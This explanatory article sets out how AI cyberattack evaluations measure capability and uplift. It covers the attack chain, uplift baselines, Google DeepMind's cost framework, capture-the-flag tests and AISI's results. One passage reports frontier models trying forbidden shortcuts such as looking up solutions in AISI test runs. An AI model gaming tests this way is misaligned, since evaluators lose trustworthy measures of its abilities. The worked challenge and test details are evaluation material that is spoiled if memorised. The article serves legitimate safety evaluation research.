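# How evaluations measure the cyberattack capabilities of AI models and the help they give attackers

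## What these evaluations measure and the terms they use

A cyber capability evaluation tests how far an AI model can carry out an attack on computer systems or help a person do so. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before a release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and research organisations such as RAND, an American non-profit, also test models. Developers use the results to decide who may use a model and under what restrictions.

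A model that finds a flaw in a program helps a programmer who wants to repair it as much as an attacker who wants to exploit it, so evaluators can conclude little about harm from the skill alone. They want to know what difference the model makes to an attacker, and at which point in the attack.

### The stages of an attack

Evaluators borrow their picture of an attack from defenders. At the American defence company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill Chains*, divided an intrusion into seven stages. They called the sequence a kill chain, after a military term; a milder name is the attack chain. Take an invented case, in which a thief wants the guest records of a small hotel group:

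1. Reconnaissance: the thief reads the group's website and its staff's public profiles, and picks out a bookings manager who handles invoices.
2. Weaponization: he prepares a false invoice with a harmful program inside it.
3. Delivery: he emails the invoice to the manager.
4. Exploitation: she opens it, and a flaw in her software lets the hidden program run.
5. Installation: the program settles on her computer, so that it survives a restart.
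6. Command and control: it contacts a machine that the thief controls, and he can now give it orders.
7. Actions on objectives: he finds the guest records, copies them and demands money.

The sequence is a chain because a failure at any link stops the thief. If the manager deletes the email, nothing after delivery happens.

Tests of an AI assistant need to show which stages of an attack it helps with, because help at some stages raises the chance of success far more than help at others. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of the seven stages succeeds or fails independently, so the chance of the whole attack is the product of the seven chances. If the thief has a 90% chance at every stage except exploitation, where he has 10%, his overall chance is about 5%. An assistant that made delivery certain would raise it to about 6%, while one that raised exploitation from 10% to 50% would raise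 it to about 27%. Evaluators use the term "bottleneck" for a stage, like exploitation in this example, that takes a large share of the attack's cost or skill. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) builds its evaluation method around bottlenecks. Real intruders do better than this arithmetic suggests because they try again. Hutchins and colleagues had in mind well-resourced groups that attempt one intrusion after another and adjust to each failure.

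The seven stages outline an attacker's progress but leave out the methods. To describe those, evaluators use ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics, which MITRE's *Get Started* page describes as the "why" of an action, and techniques, the "how". Getting into the network is a tactic, and sending a deceptive email is one technique for doing it. Another is logging in with a real employee's password, which ATT&CK lists as "Valid Accounts". A thief who had bought the manager's password would not have needed the false invoice. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) places the catalogue at a middle level of detail, between broad models such as Lockheed Martin's and databases of individual software flaws. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026),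 the October 2026 edition has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics for company networks and cloud services alone.

An evaluator can use such a catalogue to check which methods a set of tests covers and which it misses. The catalogue's entries come mostly from publicly reported incidents, but Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. The catalogue also includes techniques from published security research, but an attack that only AI makes practical would normally be added after someone had used it or written about it, which is late for a test meant to give warning.

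### Uplift

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker achieves with an AI model and what the same attacker would achieve without it. Measuring it requires the success rate without the model as well as with it, even when the rate with the model is high.

Researchers calculate uplift in different ways. If 2 attempts in 100 succeed without the model and 6 in 100 succeed with it, subtraction gives an uplift of 4 percentage points. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability of success with AI divided by the expected probability at baseline, which is 3 in this example. If the rate rises from 60 to 64 in 100, the difference is still 4 points, but the ratio is only about 1.07. Readers therefore need to know the baseline rate to interpret a claim that AI "triples" an attacker's chances.

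The word "uplift" also has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects definitions that contradict one another. A RAND paper defines uplift as any gain in human performance from access to AI. AISI uses the word for what bad actors could do with AI. OpenAI, which rarely used the term, meant the improvement of one model version over another, which doesn't involve people at all. The paper also notes that "uplift" suggests improvement, although a trial can find no effect or a harmful one. For example, an assistant has negative uplift if its bad advice leads a novice to spend three hours on an approach that doesn't work.

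Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uplift and list autonomous systems alongside them. Capability uplift lets an attacker do something previously beyond their skill. For example, a bookkeeper who has never programmed might use a model to produce a working tool for breaking into an unpatched server. Throughput uplift lets an attacker do what they already could, but faster, more cheaply or against more targets. A gang that used to write twenty convincing fraudulent emails a day in one language might now write two thousand a day in ten languages. The line between the two kinds is not always clear. A skilled gang may know how to search a large program for flaws but never do it because the search would take a year. If a model cuts that to a week, the gang has gained only speed, but its victims face an attack that nobody would have mounted before.

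Autonomous capability is what a model can do without human help once someone gives it a goal. It is a property of the model and its tools, while the two kinds of uplift are changes in what a person achieves. In the hotel case, the thief would only name the hotel group and say what he wanted, and the model would do the rest.

Some evaluations require the model to act as an agent. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent issues a command to a computer, reads the output and issues the next command until it reaches the goal or a set limit. The scaffold is the software that runs these commands and keeps track of the work. A different scaffold can let a model succeed at a task it had failed. Anthropic describes an experiment on ten simulated networks with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, which has long since been superseded. The models completed a full multistage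 attack on none of the networks by themselves, but on nine with a toolkit called Incalmo. Because the score from such a test depends on both the model and the scaffold, a report that names only the model is incomplete.

Testers usually set the allowance in tokens, the chunks of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one, that a model reads and writes. A token budget is the number of tokens they permit in one attempt. AISI's researchers say in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* that without their cap on tokens, success rates would rise so high that one of their main measures would no longer work reliably.

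### Without the model, but with what?

Uplift depends on what "without it" means. Nobody attacks a computer without any tools, so an evaluator must choose a baseline to represent the world without the tested model. Suppose 100 novices attempt a task with a search engine and 5 succeed. A second group of 100 use a rival company's model that is already on sale, and 28 succeed. A third group of 100 use the new model, and 30 succeed. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points over the search engine, which shows how far AI has changed what novices can do, and 2 points over the rival model, which shows what this release would add.

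A developer about to release a model may reasonably prefer the smaller figure, because withholding the model would protect almost nobody while the rival stays on sale. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a model with others is useful but warns against relying on that comparison alone. If every developer measures only against what is already available, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. For example, five releases that each add 5 points add 25 in total. The warning applies most strongly to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers but not a published file, so every open release permanently raises the level of help available to attackers.

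Modellers who want a fixed baseline can choose one from before AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI as its baseline. This keeps estimates from different years comparable, but the baseline describes fewer real attackers each year. Some developers' thresholds, the levels of capability at which they promise stronger protection, also include a baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that sets the threshold at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". Those tools can naturally be read to include a competitor's chatbot, in which case the threshold rises whenever a competitor releases something better.

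The baseline also includes the attacker's own skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of another field, argues that state-backed groups may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that a modest gain can matter more for them because they have the specialists and equipment to use it. The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks. An average over all users would hide these differences.

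### What a model can do, what users can get, what attackers do

People discussing these tests in public often confuse three questions. One is what the model can do without its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits meant to prevent misuse. Testers often remove these safeguards or use a version of the model that lacks them, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task.

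Users may get much less help from the released product than the model could give without safeguards. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which half of the participants with access to AI met at least one refusal. A refusal may only delay the user, so the strength of the safeguards also needs measuring. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a method in which the developer estimates the risk in three cases: the assistant is not offered, it is offered without safeguards, and it is offered with safeguards that users must spend time trying to get around. Suppose the estimates are 10, 40 and 13 harmful incidents a year. The model would then add 30 incidents without safeguards and 3 with them. A headline that used the 30 as a forecast for the product would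 overstate the added risk tenfold. Treating the 3 as a measure of the model would be just as misleading if somebody stole the model's files.

Evidence of how attackers use AI in practice comes from investigations. Rodriguez and colleagues list some routine misuse, such as reading up on known software flaws or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive. MITRE reports that the October 2026 edition of ATT&CK has an entry for a more serious case, an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Such records give only a minimum count of misuse, since they contain only what somebody noticed and disclosed. They also lag behind the models, so an absence of recorded attacks is weak evidence that a new model lacks the skill to assist them. Test scores don't fill this gap, because a high score is only weak evidence that criminals have started using the model.

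### The evidence, and the gap in it

Five kinds of evidence bear on these questions, in a grouping that follows Rodriguez and colleagues.

- Knowledge questions check whether a model knows facts about attack and defence, often by multiple choice.
- Single-skill tasks check whether it can do one thing, such as exploiting a particular flaw, and usually take the form of a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a self-contained security puzzle that the player solves by recovering a hidden string of text called the flag.
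- Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model can safely attempt an attack of many steps.
- Trials with people compare how well participants do with a model and without it.
- Forecasts of harm combine test scores with experts' judgement to estimate how many attacks would follow and what they would cost.

Only the trials measure uplift directly, and they are slow and expensive. The central difficulty of the field is that most published results come from models working alone on questions, puzzles and ranges, while most claims about danger concern what an attacker gains. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), by Liu, Yu and colleagues of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines uplift as the help that AI gives a human attacker, but measures it by having AI agents solve CTFs with no human attacker present.

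A model's solo score overstates how much the model helps people if they don't know what to ask, can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, or give up after a couple of refusals. It understates the help if a person supplies something the model lacks, such as a stolen password or the judgment to abandon a hopeless approach.

RAND has both kinds of results for the same challenges. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which used 2025 chatbots, nearly all participants failed the harder challenges with or without AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic product that runs a model as an agent on the user's own computer. It solved each of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real expertise into their prompts and stepped in only when a process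 hung. The comparison doesn't show why the results differed, because the models were newer and were also working as agents instead of answering questions. RAND also did not repeat the trial with novices operating the agent.

Still, it suggests when a solo score is a fair guide to uplift. If the user contributes only the goal, the chance of success with the model is roughly the agent's own success rate, and the uplift is that rate minus the baseline. This holds only if the user can install the agent and get past its safeguards, and if the targets resemble the test. The second condition is now the less certain one, because RAND's challenges, as Sperisen and colleagues stress, had no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond, and many real networks have them.

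## How Google DeepMind estimates which parts of an attack AI makes cheaper

Solving a puzzle shows that a model has a skill, but not how much effort that skill would save an attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to estimate this saving. They argue that the main danger from AI in this field is a sudden fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or impossible for most attackers. Finding a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, can take specialists months. If a model did most of the searching, many more groups could carry out an attack that relies on one.

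Their method has four steps:

1. Put together a "basket" of typical attacks.
2. Estimate what each stage of those attacks costs a human attacker, and mark the expensive stages as bottlenecks.
3. Build tests of the skills that the bottlenecks require.
4. Run the tests on a model and combine the results into a "cost differential score", which would express how far the model lowers the cost of the attacks in the basket.

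The basket is an idea from economics, where a statistics office measures inflation by repeatedly pricing the same selection of goods and reporting how the total changes. Google DeepMind would price the same attacks twice, once for human attackers and again for attackers who have the new model.

### Choosing the attacks

To choose the basket of attacks, Rodriguez and colleagues started with records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. They also used advice from security experts, databases of past incidents and reports by security companies. They picked types of attack that are common, do serious damage and seem likely to become easier with AI.

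They count seven archetypes. The first version of their paper, from March 2025, names and describes six:

- Phishing tricks people into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. The 2016 leak of emails from the US Democratic National Committee began this way.
- Malware is harmful software, such as the WannaCry ransomware of 2017.
- A denial-of-service attack floods a service with traffic until it stops working, as happened to the internet company Dyn in 2016.
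- In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker secretly sits between two parties and reads or alters what they send each other.
- SQL injection slips database commands into an input field on a website. The British telecoms company TalkTalk lost customer data to it in 2015.
- A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that nobody has had a chance to fix. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known case.

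These types overlap. Stuxnet was also malware, and criminals often deliver malware by phishing, so an evaluator can't treat the results for each type as describing separate attacks.

Basing the basket of attacks on real misuse keeps out attacks that only researchers worry about. The records show that hackers used AI at every stage, including late ones such as picking out the sensitive documents in a large store of files. But the records that the paper describes in most detail cover the use of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. A group that used a rival's chatbot, or ran an open-weight model on its own computers, would not appear in Google's logs. The records also show what the hackers tried, much of which may have failed.

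Google DeepMind chose the attacks in the basket partly because AI was likely to be useful in them. The basket can therefore show where help from AI would matter most, but the average saving across it would probably be higher than the average across all attacks.

### What each stage costs a human attacker

Rodriguez and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into time, labour, specialised knowledge and the difficulty of repeating the attack on more targets. To estimate the cost of each stage, they surveyed ten Google security experts about thirteen historical attacks and reported the results in the revised paper of April 2025. The experts estimated how many human-days and how much money each stage had taken, and the researchers valued labour at a salary of $500,000 a year. They set the threshold for a bottleneck at 10% of an attack's estimated resources, which is low, since seven equal stages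 would each take about 14%.

Weaponization, the preparation of the harmful file or program, made up the largest share of the cost, at 35.94%. Reconnaissance followed with 19.20%, and installation came last with 3.20%. The other four stages together accounted for about 42%.

These percentages are probably averages over all thirteen attacks, though the paper's wording could also mean that each one covers only the attacks in which that stage was a bottleneck. Every bottleneck figure is at least 10%, so the installation average of 3.20% must include attacks in which installation wasn't a bottleneck. The seven shares also add up to 100.46%, close to the 100% expected from averages over all thirteen attacks, which would be a coincidence if each average covered a different set of attacks. Rounding to two decimals explains less than a tenth of the extra 0.46 points. Perhaps some experts left a stage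 blank or gave estimates that didn't add up to 100%.

The assumed salary also affects each stage's share of the total cost. Suppose one stage takes 100 days of work and another requires $100,000 of purchases. At a salary of $500,000 for 250 working days a year, the labour costs $200,000, or two thirds of the total. For a gang that pays its programmers $50,000 a year, the same labour costs $20,000, or a sixth of the total. A high assumed salary therefore makes labour-intensive stages look like the bottlenecks, and those are also the stages where a model could replace most of the work.

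Ten experts from one company are a small panel. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes what seems to be the same exercise, or a closely related one, and mentions only one or two experts for each attack. With so few estimates per attack, nobody can separate real differences between attacks from differences of opinion between experts. The experts were also reconstructing other people's budgets from outside. The estimates don't justify two decimal places, but the broad order, with weaponization far above installation, may well hold.

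The choice of cases is another reason for caution. According to Google DeepMind, the exercise covered more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years, including state espionage, computer worms and attacks on critical infrastructure. Such attacks often need custom-built tools. A small fraud gang that buys ready-made malware would probably spend a much smaller share on weaponization and a larger share on finding and deceiving victims.

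The shares therefore describe the costs of a particular sort of attacker. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that analysts state which tools, skills and resources an attack requires and how capable the attacker is, from novices up to the most persistent professional groups. Separate cost shares for each level of attacker would be more useful than one average, but estimating them would require a much larger survey.

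### From a cheaper stage to a cheaper attack

If the cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its stages, the survey's shares are enough to translate a saving in one stage into a saving on the whole attack:

total saving = sum over all stages of (stage's share of the cost × reduction in that stage)

If a model cuts the cost of weaponization by 80% and changes nothing else, the attacker saves 0.3594 × 0.80, or about 29%, of the total cost. Making installation free would save only about 3%. The table adds a few other cases and shows how many attacks an attacker could mount with a budget that used to pay for 100.

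| What the model does | Saving on the whole attack | Attacks for the old price of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes installation free | 3% | 103 |
| Makes reconnaissance free | 19% | 124 |
| Cuts weaponization by 80% | 29% | 140 |
| Makes weaponization free | 36% | 156 |
| Cuts weaponization by 80% and reconnaissance by half | 38% | 162 |

Even a model that did all the weaponization for free would leave 64% of the cost of an attack. Weaponization and reconnaissance together make up about 55% of the cost, so a model would have to cut the cost of both by about 91% to halve the total through those two stages alone. By this measure, a model that is fairly good at every stage would lower the cost more than one that is brilliant at a single stage.

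Cutting the cost of one stage can also change which stage is the bottleneck. If weaponization's cost fell by 80%, it would make up about 10% of the new total, while reconnaissance would rise to 27% and become the most expensive stage. An evaluator who kept testing weaponization would then be testing the wrong skill, which is a good reason to repeat the bottleneck analysis whenever models improve.

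### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the attacker could already carry out every stage and would now pay less to do so. Many would-be attackers can't. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who want to steal a hotel group's database, 50 can manage every stage and another 200 can manage everything except installation. Those 200 can write the email and get their program to run, but they lose access when the victim restarts her computer. A model that solves installation cuts the first 50 people's costs by 3%, but it also raises the number of capable attackers from 50 to 250.

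A percentage saving has no meaning for the 200 newcomers, because no amount of their own work would have got them through installation. They now have access to the attack, and what matters is whether they have the resources for the remaining stages. In the terms used earlier, the formula measures throughput uplift but misses capability uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues care about both and count specialised knowledge as a cost, but an estimate in human-days records how long a skilled person took without showing how few people have the skill.

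Attackers can sometimes buy what they can't make, because criminals sell each other tools and stolen passwords. In those cases, the formula can use the market price instead of the cost of labour. It fails completely only for capabilities that nobody will sell, which are likely to be the rarest and most dangerous.

The formula also leaves out the attacker's chance of success. An attack that takes 100 days of work and succeeds one time in ten takes an average of 1,000 days per success. If a model doubles the chance of success without saving any work per attempt, that average falls to 500 days, but the formula shows no saving. This matters especially for skills such as avoiding detection. Installing a program quietly may take little time, but if the defenders notice it, the attacker loses all the money spent on earlier stages.

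Attackers also change their plans when costs change, so an average over a fixed basket of attacks can understate how much AI helps them. If AI made one method very cheap, attackers would switch to it, but the average would still be weighted toward their old methods. Measures of inflation have a similar weakness. If beef becomes expensive and people switch to chicken, a basket with a fixed amount of beef overstates what their dinners cost. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and want to keep updating the basket, but the updates depend on observed attacks, so they will tend to come after the change.

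### The fifty challenges

For the third step, Google DeepMind and outside organisations used 50 challenges that had never been public, so that a model could not have seen the answers in its training data. Some required the model to find and exploit a flaw in a single program or machine. Others required it to carry out an operation without setting off monitoring software, or to reach a goal in a small network of machines.

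The tasks were all capture-the-flag challenges. The model received a goal, a description of the environment and access to a command line, and it could issue at most 30 commands. That limit is tight for a task with many steps, since a few typing errors can use up a good part of it.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, a model that Google's later ones have left far behind. It solved 11 of the 50:

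| Difficulty | What the challenge required | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following simple orders | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | Exploiting a common flaw in an unfamiliar setting | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining two flaws | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Combining different insights and writing substantial code | 1 of 12 |

The summary in the first version of the paper gave a total of 12 solved challenges, including six easy ones and no hard ones, but the table of successes in that version matches the corrected count of 11.

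A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once, but the model was unreliable on most of the challenges it solved. On the one hard challenge it solved, it succeeded in 10% of its attempts. Across all 50 challenges, it succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts (16%).

The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (staying hidden during and after an attack), 30% in malware development, about 11% in information gathering and about 6% in exploiting flaws. These percentages are based on very few challenges. If each challenge belongs to one group, the only whole numbers that fit are 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. The model would then have solved just one challenge each in information gathering and exploitation, so the gap between those two scores is almost no evidence of a difference in skill.

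Rodriguez and colleagues found two main reasons for the failures. The model made small errors in its commands, which add up over a long sequence, and it resorted to generic strategies or kept trying slight variations of one idea. They suggest that it did better at operational security partly because those challenges needed fewer exact commands in a row. The 40% result may therefore reflect shorter tasks as much as skill at avoiding detection.

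Knowing how a defence worked also helped the model. In one challenge, it had to search a large file system without alerting a program that watched for suspicious activity. It succeeded in 50% of attempts when it could see how the program worked, and in 5% when it couldn't. Real intruders often have to guess which defences they face, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to real attacks.

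Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could neither carry out a complete attack nor help much with a high-impact one. That was a reasonable conclusion from a result of 11 out of 50, at least for this model under these conditions. They also concluded that evaluators underrate the threat from AI that helps attackers hide and keep their access. This is hard to reconcile with their own survey, because they place such skills mainly in installation and the command-and-control stage that follows, and installation was the cheapest stage. The conclusion makes more sense if hiding is valuable because it makes an attack more likely to succeed, but the cost shares don't measure that.

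### What later Gemini models scored

Scores on the hard challenges rose quickly. In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 and that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. In two of those 11, Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut. The company's experts examined the transcripts and counted both challenges, without which the score would be 9, because they judged that the model could probably have solved them in the intended way.

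The rise from 1 to 11 is too steep to be due to chance, but the test conditions also changed. For the later tests, Google DeepMind used a scaffold that prompted the model to make and revise plans and let it run scripts and search the web. The number of attempts per challenge also varied, from 10 to 200, and one success was enough to count the challenge as solved. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 attempts, 22% in 25 (roughly the average in the original test) and 87% in 200. Part of the improvement could therefore come from more attempts and better tools. Google DeepMind would have to rerun the old model under the new conditions to measure how much, and the report doesn't include that comparison.

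Once a model nearly completes a test, that test is not much use for measuring the next model. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the earlier models, reports that good new tests are becoming slower and more expensive to make because fewer experts can write questions that are hard enough. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind had prepared a second set of challenges with the same outside partner. Each of the 13 challenges simulates a whole attack in several stages, for instance reconnaissance and a first break-in, followed by mapping the network and breaking into another machine. Together they cover all seven archetypes. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish.

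The company used this score of zero to support its judgement that the model had passed the early-warning level for cyberattacks but not the level that would require stronger protections. The score suggests that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't replace a competent attacker, but it is weaker evidence about cost. By the framework's logic, savings at separate stages add up, so a model that did the reconnaissance and the first break-in and then got stuck would still have saved a human partner a lot of work. It would score zero, though, because only complete attacks count. The share of stages completed would be better evidence about cost, but the report doesn't give it.

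Google DeepMind published less detail after that. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from February, describes the model as more capable in cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level, and does not report how many challenges the model solved. In July Google DeepMind (2026) presented a specialised security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, with results on CyberGym, a test built from hundreds of real software flaws. Because CyberGym is a different test, these results can't extend the series that began with the 50 challenges. Google DeepMind's safety page, *Frontier Safety*, lists versions of its safety framework up to April 2026, but the only model it names under full safety reports is Gemini 3 Pro.

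### Solve rates as a stand-in for cost

The fourth step was supposed to produce a cost differential score. Rodriguez and colleagues explain how to calculate one, by taking a weighted average of the savings measured in each test, with more weight for common or critical attacks, but they don't publish any scores. They publish a coloured grid instead, with types of attack down the side and the seven stages across the top, in which the colour shows the potential for cost reduction. Google DeepMind's published cyber results for Gemini 3 Pro don't include a cost differential score either. They consist of solved challenges, which the company describes as a proxy for uplift.

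It is hard to estimate an attacker's savings from the share of challenges a model solves, because a large change in the solve rate can make little difference to the saving. Suppose a stage takes an expert ten days and costs $20,000. A model attempts it for $20 and succeeds 5% of the time, so one success costs $400 on average. If the attacker can recognise a success and failures don't harm him, he saves 98%. Raising the success rate tenfold, to 50%, lowers the cost to $40 but increases the saving only to 99.8%.

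With other assumptions, a model with a high solve rate can save the attacker nothing. If he needs eleven days to check the model's work, paying the expert would have been better. If each failed attempt is likely to alert the defenders, a model that succeeds 5% of the time may hurt the attacker more than it helps. A test of the model alone doesn't include the time spent checking its work, and many tests have no defenders who could respond to a failure.

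Rodriguez and colleagues published only success rates, although they had proposed three measures that would have come closer to measuring cost: how long a model, or a person using it, takes to finish a task compared with a person who has only ordinary tools; how much expertise the user has to put into the prompts; and how easily the attacker can repeat the task on more targets.

Later reports include only part of the missing measurements. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro worked faster than people on certain tasks, such as well-defined uses of security tools, though Google DeepMind gives no figures. The company tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation for reasoning. After accounting for the cost of running the model, it found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. An attacker with a fixed budget would therefore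 have reason to leave the mode off. However, this comparison doesn't show how the model compares with a human expert in either mode.

The framework's estimate of savings is currently a judgement. Google DeepMind had experts estimate how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate, and used those estimates to interpret the test results. This is a sensible use of expertise, and the company is open about it, but both numbers in the formula, the stage's share of the cost and the reduction in that cost, come largely from opinion. The tests help check whether the estimated reduction is plausible.

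### What defenders can do with the estimates

Rodriguez and colleagues also want the framework to show defenders which stages of an attack AI is about to make cheaper, so that they can strengthen their defenses there first. A company can't strengthen everything at once, and a score on a hacking test alone doesn't help it choose. If reconnaissance is becoming cheap, for example, the company can publish less about its staff and systems. A rough ranking of the stages is enough for this purpose, and the survey can provide one even if its percentages are far off.

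The estimates can also make security exercises more realistic. Many companies hire a "red team" to attack them with the methods of a particular group. Rodriguez and colleagues give APT42 as an example, a state-sponsored Iranian espionage group known for elaborate deception. A red team that knows which stages AI has made cheaper can imitate how APT42 might operate with a good model, perhaps by sending many more tailored messages than the group has managed so far.

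Defences can also be measured by the time they add to an attack. A filter on the model that forces attackers to rephrase every request adds hours to weaponization, while a better alarm system adds hours to installation. In principle, a defender could compare the two and fund whichever adds more time, but a precise comparison would require measuring those hours first.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, recommends that evaluators name the bottleneck a model removes or weakens and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. They should also name the human work that remains and consider whether the same skill helps defenders. Google DeepMind's framework covers bottlenecks and defence well, but its only measure of the size of the change is solve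 rates, which the company has not published for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

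## Single-skill tests with capture-the-flag challenges and real software

A single-skill test gives a model one job, such as unscrambling a file or making a program crash, and a computer checks the result. Google DeepMind's 50 challenges were single-skill tests. Evaluators can run such tests many times and give every model the same job, which makes models easy to compare. How much a good score proves depends on the job and what the evaluators counted as success.

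### One challenge from prompt to score

*Cybench* (2024) is an early public set of 40 CTFs. Each task has a description of the goal, some starter files and an evaluator, which is the program that checks the answer. The model works in an isolated environment with ordinary software tools. Take an invented challenge about a bakery that has scrambled its bread recipe with a home-made code:

1. The description asks the model to unscramble the recipe and submit the flag hidden in it.
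2. The starter files are the scrambled recipe and the short program that scrambled it. They sit in a sealed-off part of a computer with no internet connection.
3. The model reads the program and sees that it moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. The files don't reveal the number.
4. Only 25 shifts are possible, so the model writes a few lines of code to try them all. Moving the letters back three places turns "iodj{zdup-euhdg}" into "flag{warm-bread}".
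5. The model submits the flag. The evaluator compares it with the stored answer and gives a score of 1. Any other answer scores 0.

If the model solves a challenge in four of five attempts and runs out of tokens in the other, its success rate is 80%, but a report that counts challenges solved at least once would list the challenge as solved.

The automatic check needs no human judgement, but it covers only the final answer. A model that cracks the code and then mistypes one letter scores 0, the same as a model that never opens the file. *Cybench* added subtasks for this reason. In the bakery challenge, a subtask could be to find how many places the program shifts each letter.

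Scores can also overstate a model's skill if it gets the correct flag through a forbidden shortcut, such as looking up the solution online. Models tried shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's test runs, depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI staff review transcripts by hand to keep such attempts from inflating published scores, according to the institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

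Evaluators also rate each challenge's difficulty, but they have no common scale. The Cybench tasks come from four hacking competitions, so the benchmark rates each one by the time the first human team took to solve it. These times range from 2 minutes to 25 hours, according to Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*. An ordinary professional would probably take longer than the fastest team in a competition. AISI rates tasks by the experience a person would need. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, uses a difficulty score called SOLVE.

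### What success proves

Evaluators use four main designs, and success means something different in each.

| Design | What the model has to do | What success proves |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Answer questions about attack and defence | The model knows the answer or guessed it |
| CTFs | Recover a flag from a system built to be breakable | It can find and use a flaw that the designers planted |
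| Known vulnerabilities | Trigger or exploit a flaw that someone has already found in real software | It can turn information about a real flaw into a crash or a working attack |
| Unplanted flaws | Reach a security goal in real software with no set route | It can find a route that the evaluators didn't supply |

Knowledge tests are the quickest to run. AISI describes the usual method as asking a model hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically. But a model that can explain how a vulnerability works may still be unable to exploit it.

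A CTF requires the model to act, but the player knows from the start that a solution exists, such as a way to break the code in the bakery challenge. An attacker who looks at a real company's website has no such guarantee and may waste weeks on a system with no flaw they can reach.

The Cybench tasks no longer challenge the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, essentially reached the maximum score, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the model's public test results by the research organisation Epoch AI.

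### AISI's narrow suite

AISI has its own set of CTFs, which it calls narrow tasks because each one tests specific skills. They include breaking codes, attacking websites and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, gives the following breakdown for 70 of the tasks:

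| Level | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The full suite had 96 tasks by then, but AISI used the smaller set to compare new models with old ones. A few months earlier, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had reported 95 tasks in the suite. The same model can have different averages over 70 tasks and over 95, so it matters which set a score comes from.

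No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave that model a 73% success rate at this level. When AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the comparison looked like this:

| Model | Success rate on expert tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

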